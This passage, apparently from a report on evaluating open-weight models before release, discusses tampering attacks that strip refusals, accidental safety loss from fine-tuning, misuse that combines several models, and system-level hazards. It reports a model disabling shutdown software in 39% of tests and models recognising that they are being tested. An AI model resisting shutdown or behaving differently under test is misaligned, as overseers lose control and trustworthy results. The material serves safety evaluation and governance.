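A developer can also try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the model was more than ten times as resistant to learning hazardous biological abilities through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. The filtering needed less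 than 1% of the computing used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

This is the most promising result on durable safeguards so far, but it has limits. The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when O'Brien and colleagues gave it a text containing the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper. An attacker with web search could supply such texts. The model also resisted thousands of steps of retraining, but the retraining could still cost little.

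OpenAI had less success when it filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose training data hadn't been halved in the same way. Perhaps the results differ because half a dataset still leaves a lot to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that the success of filtering probably depends on how a developer does it and is greater for whole fields of science than for habits such as refusing.

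Filtering is harder for the example developer, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. It is still unclear whether filtering can prevent exploitation without also preventing repair. A coding model that knew nothing about security flaws would also write worse code. Filtering has to happen before training, so once a model is finished, the developer can apply it only to later models.

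### How a reassuring result can mislead

The simplest mistake is to use weak attackers. If two junior engineers spend a weekend trying to remove the model's refusals and fail, the board has learned little about what a skilled attacker could do. Even OpenAI's specialists admitted that their training data were limited and their tools basic, so a determined attacker might have got more capability from gpt-oss.

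No team can try every attack, but *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) offers some guidance on which to choose. The study tested models trained to refuse dangerous requests or forget dangerous knowledge, using attacks that changed the models internally and attacks that manipulated requests. A few underlying factors accounted for much of how well models resisted the various attacks, and the success of some kinds of tampering correlated with the success of held-out attacks that manipulated requests. A small, varied set of attacks may therefore reveal a good deal about how well a model would resist others, though it can still miss a new attack that works differently. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a shared collection of attacks and measures, so a developer can compare its results with other people's.

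Another common problem is running too few trials. If a model fails to break into a network ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time. With 100 failures out of 100, that upper limit falls to about 3%. Attackers can also keep trying, and an attack that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts.

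Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. They considered this practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but risky for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. A tester should therefore report results for as many attempts as the attacker could make.

Small changes to a test can also produce very different results. In October 2026 the Chinese safety group Fangcun AI tested another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. A developer could truthfully publish either number. The 39% is close to Concordia AI's 40%, but it comes from a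 different model and test, so it doesn't confirm the earlier figure.

Both groups say their model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test, which makes the shutdown results hard to interpret. A model might behave better when the situation looks monitored, or worse when it looks fictional. Testers can make the task look more like ordinary work and report how often the model showed signs of recognising the test. Concordia AI also checked its logs for cases where the model had refused a test of ability or taken a shortcut to the answer, since either can distort a score.

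Testers often use another language model to grade the thousands of answers that these tests produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that such judges do not reliably measure how well a model resists attack. People with relevant expertise should grade a random sample of the answers, including some that the automated judge labelled harmless.

The choice of tests can also make a model look better than it is. NIST reports that CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4. The model did worse on some benchmarks that were missing from DeepSeek's own report. Developers usually want high scores when they test for ability but low scores when they test for danger, so they may be tempted to choose danger tests that are hard for the model. Committing to a dated list of tests in advance makes this harder.

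### How much testing a release needs

Few developers come close to this standard. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices, mostly designed for closed models, don't account for the particular risks of open weights. They propose evaluation approaches proportional to those risks. They also reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and found that only one met the approaches they number 1 to 4, while most met none.

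Their review shows that developers rarely test in this way, but the 36 other families were not necessarily all dangerous. A million-dollar retraining test would be wasted on a small model when people can already download far more capable ones. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) applies a principle from European law, that a required test should not impose an excessive burden. It recommends that researchers document how informative an evaluation is and how much work it takes, so that a developer can choose the easier of two equally effective tests.

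A developer can sensibly start with cheap tests and continue only while further results could change the release decision. The example team could first remove its model's refusals and compare it with the best existing open-weight model, also without refusals. If its own model is far behind in every area of concern, the team could stop after a few further checks. If it is close or ahead, the team should pay for specialist retraining and outside review. DeepSeek's policy likewise requires more approval for models that match the strongest open-weight ones.

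The team should also do more testing when it knows less about the model. A new architecture or unusual training method makes earlier results a poor guide, even if the model's headline scores are ordinary.

### What a good result supports

Success in these tests is more informative than failure. If the testers break into a hospital network with an altered copy for $9,000, they have shown that it can be done for that amount, whatever later tests find. If they fail, they have shown only that they couldn't do it with the methods, money and time they had.

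A good result therefore supports only a limited claim. Suppose three specialists work for four weeks with $10,000 of computing, try six kinds of attack, and never get the model to break into a network that existing open-weight models can't. The safety team can tell the board that attackers with similar skill, money and methods would probably also fail, but not that the model is safe. The claim is weaker for a state hacking unit, and it weakens over time as people find cheaper attacks and build better tools. It also doesn't cover harm that depends on where and how somebody uses the model.

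The results in the example, whose numbers are all invented, are less reassuring. The team tests each version once on each of 40 simulated hospital networks and runs the same tests on the best existing open-weight model.

| Version | Cost of the changes | Networks entered by the new model | Networks entered by the existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | None | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Without refusals | $800 | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
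| Without refusals and with training in hacking | $9,000 | 14 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

If the team had stopped at the first row, it would have called the new model safer than the existing one, which people can already download. In the second row, the two look about equal. In the third, the new model's success rate is 20 percentage points higher. With only 40 attempts per model, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 38 points, so the team repeats that test with more attempts. The new model still succeeds more often, and it repeatedly enters several networks that the existing model never enters.

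The cost is under the $10,000 limit, so U3 applies and publishing the weights now would be an unsafe control action. Once hospitals have repaired the flaws they found during early access, the team can update the simulated networks to match and repeat the test in the third row.

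## Hazards that testing the model alone does not show

Suppose the hospitals finish their repairs and the example developer repeats its test. This time the altered copy enters no network that existing open-weight models can't. Model-level evaluations test a model by itself, apart from the products, users and institutions around it. The invented coding model has now passed all of them, but it can still contribute to a death.

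### A harmless request with write access

A software firm (also invented) keeps patient records for a group of clinics. It uses the model to find and merge pairs of records that belong to the same patient, and the model gets 99.9% of the pairs right. At first the model suggests 200 merges a day, and a clerk must approve each one. About one suggestion every five days is wrong, and the clerk catches most of these.

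The firm then gives the model write access to the live database and lets it clear the backlog overnight with nobody watching. It merges 20,000 pairs of records, 20 of them wrongly. One wrong merge combines the records of two women with the same name and date of birth, and the merged record omits one woman's penicillin allergy. At 4 a.m. the backup system copies the new records over the old ones, and at 9 a.m. a doctor prescribes penicillin to the woman who is allergic to it.

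The weights were the same throughout, and the refusals made no difference because the request was harmless. Dries Buytaert's *Responsibility follows control* (2026) describes the general situation, in which a model can generate a database command but the command runs only if the people who set up the tools and permissions have allowed it.

In STPA terms, the unsafe control action belongs to the firm:

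*The firm gives the model write access to live patient records when nobody checks the changes before doctors rely on them and nobody can restore the old records.*

None of the developer's five hazards covers this, so the team adds a sixth. **H6** is that a deployed model can make harmful changes that nobody can stop or reverse in time, which could lead to L1 (death or serious injury). In the loss scenario, the developer published the 99.9% score, which was accurate, without knowing that the database existed. The firm took the score as a sign that the model could work alone.

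### Why safety belongs to the system

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that most safety questions cannot be answered without specifying where and how people will use the model. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening something harmful. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attacks arrive, such as in filters that scan incoming email.

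Their argument is mostly about misuse. The corresponding argument about accidents comes from system safety, the branch of engineering behind STPA. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) treat benchmark scores and resistance to attack as properties of a component. A responsible developer needs both to be good, but they don't establish safety on their own. *When Openness Fails* (2025) gives the example of a car, whose safety depends on how the self-driving software uses the brakes, what stopping distance it must keep, and whether the dashboard warns the driver.

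The harm in the clinic example depended on permissions and oversight, but other differences matter as much. If the firm had used a practice database of invented patients, the same 20 mistakes would have harmed nobody. A tool that finds flaws in a hospital's network is less dangerous if the hospital has already fixed them. An app that gives blunt medical advice is more dangerous if its users are 14 years old.

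Model tests are still useful, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. A model that can't find flaws in software won't find them in any deployment. The tests give a rough upper limit for some harms, but they can't show how close a particular deployment will come to it.

### Fine-tuning that weakens refusals by accident

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) sent 330 harmful requests to two models before and after fine-tuning them on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5. After a single pass through the Alpaca data, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

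Those models are old, but *SafeTune* (2026) lists studies that replicated the effect across several families of open-weight models. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. Screening the training data for harmful material doesn't prevent this, because the data contains none. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the share of harmful requests that models complied with from below 10% to as much as 87%. The researchers had selected those recordings, so a typical firm's fine-tuning would probably weaken safety less.

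In Qi and colleagues' experiments, refusals about malware and fraud were among those that weakened most, so an average score could look acceptable even when a coding model had lost the refusals it most needs. Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data helped only partly. With 500 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of worst answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still more than three times the original level, and 1,000 examples did no better.

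The developer's test of a copy fine-tuned on business data can't cover every reuser's data. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 adapted versions of four small open-weight models on Hugging Face. The refusal check that the example team wants in its fine-tuning tools is therefore more useful than another test of the original weights, at least for firms that use those tools.

### Other models, other components and unfamiliar settings

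The phishing argument has weakened a little since 2024, because models now often carry out a whole task. An agent that writes the email, builds a fake login page and sends both has enough context to recognize the scam and refuse. But an attacker can split the task among several models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) found that when a frontier model helped a weak model with related, harmless tasks, the pair succeeded at harmful tasks more often than either model alone. A developer that tests its model only by itself would miss the harm an attacker could do by combining it with models they already have.

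Accidents can also arise when a model is combined with other components. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a company's imaginary support chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. An open-weight model then writes a therapeutic reply, and the company ends up with a formal report about the employee, who was only having a bad week. The reply might pass any test of the model. The mistake came from how the parts fed into each other, and usually nobody can see all of them. Public weights only partly solve that problem, since the database, the outside service and the company's rules can all stay private.

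A component that worked safely in one setting can be dangerous in another. When Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. According to Kroll and colleagues, the airliner's version had important differences that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Someone who reuses a model and relies on its published test results makes a similar argument, often without knowing the original setting.

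Kroll and colleagues also describe an American system that chose patients for extra care, using past healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the system underestimated how ill they were. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed this, because finding the problem required asking what the hospital was using the prediction for.

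### One flaw in many products

When many firms build on the same weights, they copy the same flaws. Casper and colleagues put downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at over three million a month. Not every download leads to a product, and automated systems account for some of them, but a weakness in that model could still reach many people.

Suppose ten neighbouring hospitals each use a coding model with a 1% chance of leaving a particular security hole. The chance that all ten have the hole is practically zero if they use ten unrelated models, but 1% if they all use the same one. The average number of exposed hospitals is 0.1 either way. Sharing a model makes the hospitals more likely to fail together, which matters because a hospital under attack normally sends its ambulances to another nearby.

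Researchers call this kind of dependence monoculture, after the farming of a single crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal argument to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each decision-maker but leaves society worse off. But Raghavan's later paper with Hedden, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), concludes that the common objections to monoculture fail and that the others are not decisive. That paper mainly discusses decisions such as hiring and lending, where no attacker is looking for a weakness to exploit everywhere at once.

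The similarity between different models is also hard to measure. Jo (2026, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*) shows that estimates of it can fall almost to zero depending on which models the analyst includes and how much agreement they expect by chance. This uncertainty matters less for exact copies, which share the same flaw until somebody changes them.

Using a variety of models may give less protection than it seems. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that distillation (training one model on another's outputs) spreads weaknesses between models with different names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed ones.

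Using the same coding model to write code, review it and design the tests creates a further problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that the model will tend to miss the same flaws at all three stages. If so, a firm that counts on three independent checks could have something closer to one.

### Fixes that reusers do not install

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and its own tests reportedly missed that the new version flattered users excessively and affirmed harmful behaviour, including self-harm. After people outside the company noticed, OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn from the people who already had it.

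An open-weight developer can publish a corrected model, but each reuser must notice, trust and install it. A firm that fine-tuned the old version must usually repeat the fine-tuning on the new one and retest its product. *Safety Direction Adapter* proposes a patch that restores safety to fine-tuned models without further training, which could make updating easier. Copies that their owners no longer maintain would still go unpatched.

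Nobody knows how many copies stay out of date, because nobody can count private ones. Announcing a fix also reveals to attackers where the unrepaired copies are weak. The safest assumption for H3 (flawed copies staying in use) is that some reusers will never update, so the developer should assess how bad each flaw would be if it were permanent.

### Harms that depend mainly on capability

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

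For other harms, protection depends largely on whether the person running the model wants to prevent them. The clinics' software firm would have added a check if it had seen the need. But a criminal who wants to break into a hospital chooses the tools, grants the permissions and removes any oversight. The system around the model then offers no protection, so only the limits of the model's ability and the hospital's defences can prevent the break-in.

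| Harm | What mostly decides whether it happens | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal breaks into a hospital's network | The model's hacking ability and the hospital's defences | Altered weights, with the tools an attacker would use |
| Somebody gets expert help with a biological weapon | The model's ability, and access to a laboratory and materials | Altered weights |
| A criminal sends phishing emails | Email filters and wary readers, since many models can write the email | The filters |
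| An app gives a teenager dangerous advice | Fine-tuning, filters and age checks | The finished app |
| An agent damages patient records | Permissions, checks and backups | The finished system |
| One flaw affects many products | How many products share the model, and how quickly reusers update | Several products, with the same fault in each |

For the first two rows, testing the weights before release is the developer's last firm control. Buytaert generally favours open release, but accepts that if a model made mass-casualty harm much easier, its release "could be the last moment anyone had meaningful control". As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that point, but he expected that one eventually would.

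A harm can also move from one side to the other as models improve. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models' ability to find software vulnerabilities automatically added little risk. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox have made that judgement out of date. Developers should therefore check which side each harm is on for every new model.

### Testing whole systems

The example team can't test every possible deployment. If it described each one by its tools, permissions, data, users, oversight and the defences of likely targets, and allowed only three settings for each, there would be 3⁶, or 729, combinations. It can choose a few that between them cover the most common use, the loosest permissions a real firm might grant, and the users with most to lose. The team chooses these (all invented):

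| Deployment | What the model can do | Who oversees it | What the team wants to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff search their own network for flaws | Read network data | Two security specialists | Does it report flaws without exposing patient data? |
| A small firm fine-tunes it on its own code | Suggest code | One busy programmer | Do the refusals weaken, and does the programmer notice insecure code? |
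| A records firm runs it overnight | Change live records | Nobody until morning | Can staff find and reverse a wrong change before clinics open? |
| A school offers it as a programming tutor | Talk to pupils | A teacher who reads some of the conversations | What happens when a pupil stops asking about programming? |

The team then builds each system and tries to make it fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes system safety assessments as checking whether a system keeps working despite human error, insider threats or component failure. For the overnight agent, the team might plant 20 pairs of patients with matching names, switch off the backup, and give the morning staff no warning.

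*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) offers a sensible standard for passing: errors should be visible, contestable, containable and recoverable. In the clinic example, a wrong merge would have to appear in a log that somebody reads. The patient or her doctor would need a way to dispute it, the agent would have to stop after a set number of changes, and the old record would have to survive for at least a week. The original deployment would have failed most of these requirements, even though its model was right 99.9% of the time.

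The next step is trials with real partners, because the team's own versions will reflect its assumptions about how people work. The Consensus compares field tests to drug trials, which start small and gradually expand to find side effects. Partners who need to fine-tune the model can do so through a hosted service, without receiving the weights. Partners who volunteer for a safety trial are probably more careful than the average reuser, so the developer should include at least one small firm with no security staff, and pay it for its time if necessary.

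Testers can easily overlook differences in safety between languages. In the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026, participants from 14 countries tested AI apps for data leaks in English and regional languages, and found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages. Testing only in English reveals little about how safe an app will be in a clinic that works in Tamil.

The results are useful to other people only if they know what the team tested. The Consensus recommends recording the version of the system, its environment, the task, how testers drew out the model's abilities, what counted as success, and the assumptions that connect the result to a real risk. The example team adds a list of what it left out, with a decision beside each item:

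- **Languages other than English:** test two more before release.
- **Copies compressed to run on laptops:** repeat the refusal tests.
- **Agents that control industrial equipment:** no test, because the team has no partner with a suitable site. The release notes will say so.
- **Chains that include other companies' models:** one trial with a partner, and no claim about other combinations.

The third item is uncomfortable because the developer can't stop anyone from connecting the model to a chemical plant. The board has to decide whether it would still publish the model if it knew somebody would do this.

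## Writing constraints on reusers and contexts of use

To keep its model from being used in chemical plants, the fictional developer can forbid that use in the licence, warn against it in the documentation, or get other organisations to agree to prevent it. Such constraints are easy to write, but it is much harder to find someone who would notice a breach and could act on it.

### From a hazard to somebody's duty

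Under H6, a deployed model makes harmful changes that nobody can stop or reverse in time. To turn this into a constraint on a reuser, the team has to fill in six blanks. For the firm that keeps patient records, it might write:

- **Who:** a company that runs the model for clinics
- **Must do or avoid what:** keep the old version of every changed record for 30 days, and have a named person review the changes before the clinics open
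- **In what context:** whenever the model can change live patient records
- **Who can enforce it:** the clinics, through their contract with the company
- **How they would notice a breach:** each month, a clinic picks ten changed records and asks the company to restore them
- **What follows:** the company removes the model's write access until it passes

A clause is checkable if two people who see the same evidence would agree on whether somebody broke it. A clause such as "Users must deploy the model responsibly and with appropriate human oversight" would not meet this standard. The records firm could have claimed to comply with it on the night of the wrong merges, since its staff looked at the database every morning.

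The team rewrites its other clauses in the same way, again with invented details.

| Hazard | Vague clause | Checkable clause | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H1:** people who intend serious harm run the model without safeguards | "Do not use the model for harmful purposes." | The hosting platform must remove any copy without refusals within 24 hours of a report. | The developer checks whether the page is still up. If it is, the developer moves its official download elsewhere. |
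| **H2:** reusers rely on safeguards that no longer work | "Maintain appropriate safeguards." | Anyone who uploads a fine-tuned copy must publish its score on the developer's refusal test. | The platform hides copies without a score, retests one in 20, and closes the accounts of people who falsify scores. |
| **H3:** flawed copies stay in use | "Keep the model up to date." | A company that sells a product built on the model must install security fixes within 14 days or switch the model off. | Customers can see the version number, and may stop paying if it is out of date. |

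The new H1 clause binds the platform because the developer can find it, but the clause has no effect on a copy of the model on a criminal's own computer.

Some published terms are close to this standard. *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B* (2026) describes a small model that turns requests in Tajik into commands for other software. The model is intended only for settings where a person or an automatic check examines each command before it changes anything. An honest developer can follow this limit, but a statement of intended use doesn't oblige anyone to.

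Other clauses fail because nobody can detect a breach. Duan (2025), in *Output derivatives clause*, withdrew a draft licence meant to cover models trained on another model's outputs, partly because there is no reliable way to tell whether such training has happened. A revised draft, posted under the same title, requires a notice on models trained this way, which still relies on people to disclose the training.

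A rule that nobody can check can also hurt honest users. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers.

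### What each instrument can do

The developer has several ways to put a constraint on reusers.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Cost to honest users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence | Hardly anyone, since it sets few conditions | Very little | It contains no limits on use to enforce |
| Use-restricted licence or acceptable-use policy | People who take the model under its terms | Legal advice, and sometimes an abandoned project | Copies lose the terms, or the owner can't find the offender |
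| Gated download with identity checks | Approved applicants | Delay, loss of privacy and mistaken refusals | An applicant lies or passes on the file |
| Hosting-platform rules | Account holders on that platform | Slower uploads and wrongful removals | People use another platform or share files privately |
| Deployment guide or model card | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it | Time to read it | People ignore it or never see it |
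| Safety filter shipped with the weights | Nobody, since running it is optional | Extra computing and blocked legitimate requests | The reuser leaves it out |

### Licences and use policies

Most popular open-weight models have permissive licences. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 leading models on Hugging Face and found that 61.4% used licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let people do almost anything with a model. Another 17.8% had custom licences with rules on use, and 3.4%, all versions of Google's Gemma, had a separate use policy.

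Permissive licences save honest users a lot of trouble. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run OpenAI's gpt-oss on classified networks without negotiating a usage policy. The licence gives the same freedom to all other users, including hospitals and criminals.

Some developers try to combine a permissive licence with a separate use policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* argues that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for this, because the licence grants broad, unconditional rights, doesn't require users to accept it, and lists all the conditions for passing on copies. The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) releases its weights under Apache 2.0, but behind a gated download that records each person's agreement to a use policy. That agreement might bind the person who clicked, but if they give the file to someone else, as Apache 2.0 allows,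 the recipient has agreed to nothing. The project does not claim that its arrangements are legally sufficient.

Some licences restrict how a model may be used. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes Responsible AI Licences, which let people modify a model but forbid harmful uses and generally apply the same limits to modified versions. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence incorporates a use policy by reference, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026).

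Honest users can find it hard to work out which terms apply. Three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 are under Apache 2.0, but the 3-billion-parameter version is under a research licence that prohibits commercial use. *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, advises companies to check each model's licence, because one developer may release permissive and restricted versions on the same day.

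Licence restrictions can seriously affect people with few alternatives. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined speech models for Central Kurdish that had inherited a ban on commercial use from the weights they started from and a ban on derivatives from the audiobooks used in training. It is debatable whether anyone may even convert the models to a lower-precision number format. This uncertainty might deter careful developers, but it would not stop careless ones who don't read the licence. These terms concerned copyright, but a vague ban on "high-risk" uses would cause the same problem.

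Enforcement is also difficult. The nonprofit Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* notes that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence, and that someone has to pay for enforcement. It is also uncertain whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, a developer would have to rely on a contract, which is hard to enforce against someone who never agreed to it.

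The developer first has to notice the breach, though. According to *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, the coding company Cursor built a product on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 without disclosing it, and an outside developer found the connection within hours in data that Cursor's service returned. Moonshot called the arrangement an authorised partnership, so there may have been no breach. But the case shows how much detection can depend on outsiders having something to inspect, and they have nothing to inspect when a criminal runs a model privately.

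### Gated downloads

"Gated" can mean several things. A page that records a name and a click gives the developer evidence that someone agreed to the terms, and requiring proof of identity as well lets the developer refuse people. The think tank CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that, in future, developers might release some weights only to verified users for approved purposes in high-stakes fields.

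Restricting downloads to approved applicants works best for a small group. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved applicant has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others. With 20 hospitals, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. With 1,000 applicants it is over 99.99%, so the developer should assume that the weights will become public. At any realistic leak rate, a large enough group will almost certainly leak them.

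Identity checks also shut out people with good reasons to want the model. A student may have no institution to vouch for her, and a journalist may not want the developer to know what he is studying. If the checks delay criminals by only a week, that delay doesn't justify excluding these people, though it could if hospitals need the week to finish their repairs.

### Guides, model cards and filters

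A model card describes a model, its tests and its limits. A deployment guide explains how to build a product with the model. Model cards often rule out certain uses. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found some that excluded safety-critical systems and others that warned against using the model without human supervision. Özcan and colleagues explain that Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages open-weight developers to focus on adding safeguards before release, documenting their models clearly and telling reusers about risks.

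For the records firm, a good guide would have been more useful than a stricter licence. It would have corrected the firm's false belief by saying that the 99.9% score comes from merges that a clerk reviewed, and that users should not give the model write access unless they can restore every record. The guide should put this warning beside the score, since people who copy the score may not read a warning on page 40.

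A card can also help reusers check that they have the right file. The developer of the Tajik model compared the digital fingerprint of the published file with that of the file it had tested. If the example developer publishes its file's fingerprint in the card, a hospital can check that its download matches. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, but a mismatch doesn't show whether the change is dangerous.

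Developers can also ship a filter, usually a second model that screens requests and answers, such as Meta's Llama Guard. Running it is optional, but Tse and colleagues argue that it still prevents accidental misuse, deters unsophisticated users and gives other developers a starting point. Installing it by default should help, because a busy programmer is more likely to keep a filter that is already running than to add one. However, the programmer will probably switch it off if it blocks too many legitimate requests. This is a risk for a security model, because a hospital's request to find a flaw can look just like an attacker's.

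### Whether restrictions survive re-uploading

All these written terms work only if people can see them. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures how often restrictions remain visible as people modify models and upload the results.

The researchers collected details of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025, and used the model cards, tags and names to identify 1,033,781 links between models and the models they came from. A program searched the licences for restrictions on uses such as surveillance or malware. The researchers checked the program against 200 licence texts that a person and a language model had each labelled. Of the licences it flagged, 96% contained such restrictions, and it flagged 91% of the licences that contained them. Starting with 1,916 restricted models, they followed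 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of modification.

The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. On that curve:

share still showing the restriction = 0.5^(steps ÷ 1.31)

This gives about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. If the example model followed the same pattern, and one person fine-tuned it, a second merged the result with another model and a third compressed the merged model, about one in five of the final copies would still show the developer's restrictions.

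Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from public information which terms applied to a model. After one step, an outsider could do so for only 38% of models. The share rose above half at some of the next few steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call seven steps the "governance horizon" because from there on, at least 80% of models lack enough public evidence to identify their terms. The name makes the problem sound more distant than it is, since outsiders already can't identify the terms for most models after one step.

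Missing information was the main cause. A person who uploads a compressed copy may leave the licence field blank. People who merge models also have to reconcile different licence terms. When only some of the parent models were restricted, 6.6% of the merged models had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all were restricted. That difference is small, and the age of the models may explain part of it.

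Licence terms carry over better in ordinary software. Xu and colleagues tracked strict licences through packages for the programming language Python. On a scale where the original packages scored 1, the average strictness of packages that depended on them fell to 0.42 two steps down the dependency chain, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three steps. Python packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, so a tool can look up the licence terms. A fine-tuned model is only a new set of numbers, so someone has to write the terms down again.

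More licence terms are lost when a model is built into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written for machine learning were kept in only 4.2% of these cases. It advises owners who need compliance to use contracts or gated access as well as a licence.

Platforms could fix some of this. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, the platform filled in missing licences by copying the terms of earlier versions. Doing this for fewer than half of the unlabelled models didn't change the horizon, because many families had no terms to copy. Requiring every model to have a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, worked better. When applied to 75% of the unlabelled models, it increased the average horizon from seven steps to nearly 20. But that default would also burden users with restrictions that some models' makers never wanted.

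The study covers one platform on one date. It excludes repositories with restricted access, so it provides little evidence about gated models. Xu and colleagues also stress that a restriction may still apply in law after its notice has disappeared. But the restriction does little to prevent accidents if firms have never seen it.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The law can also place duties on people who modify a model, whatever its licence allows. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider under EU rules once the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the modified model poses systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the AI Act's stricter duties. Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to help them comply with these duties (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI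 Code of Practice*, 2025).

"Significantly" is vague, so guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 suggest a rough measure: the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original model. For the example model, which took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, that is 4 × 10²⁴. If a small firm fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of its own code, it uses:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations

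That is about 0.005% of the original training, so the firm would be far below the threshold. This is sensible for a firm that only wants better suggestions for its programmers.

Removing the model's refusals costs $800 in the example and uses far less compute than the threshold. A regulator could still argue that this significantly changes the systemic risk, but the compute threshold wouldn't flag it. Whoever makes the change may also be anonymous or outside Europe. Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who is responsible when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes. The example team therefore shouldn't count on EU law to stop anyone from sharing an altered copy.

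### What guidance asks of adapters and platforms

In September 2026 China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published updated guidance, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. It calls for separate safety responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users. Anyone who adapts a model and offers their version as a service could have duties in more than one of these roles.

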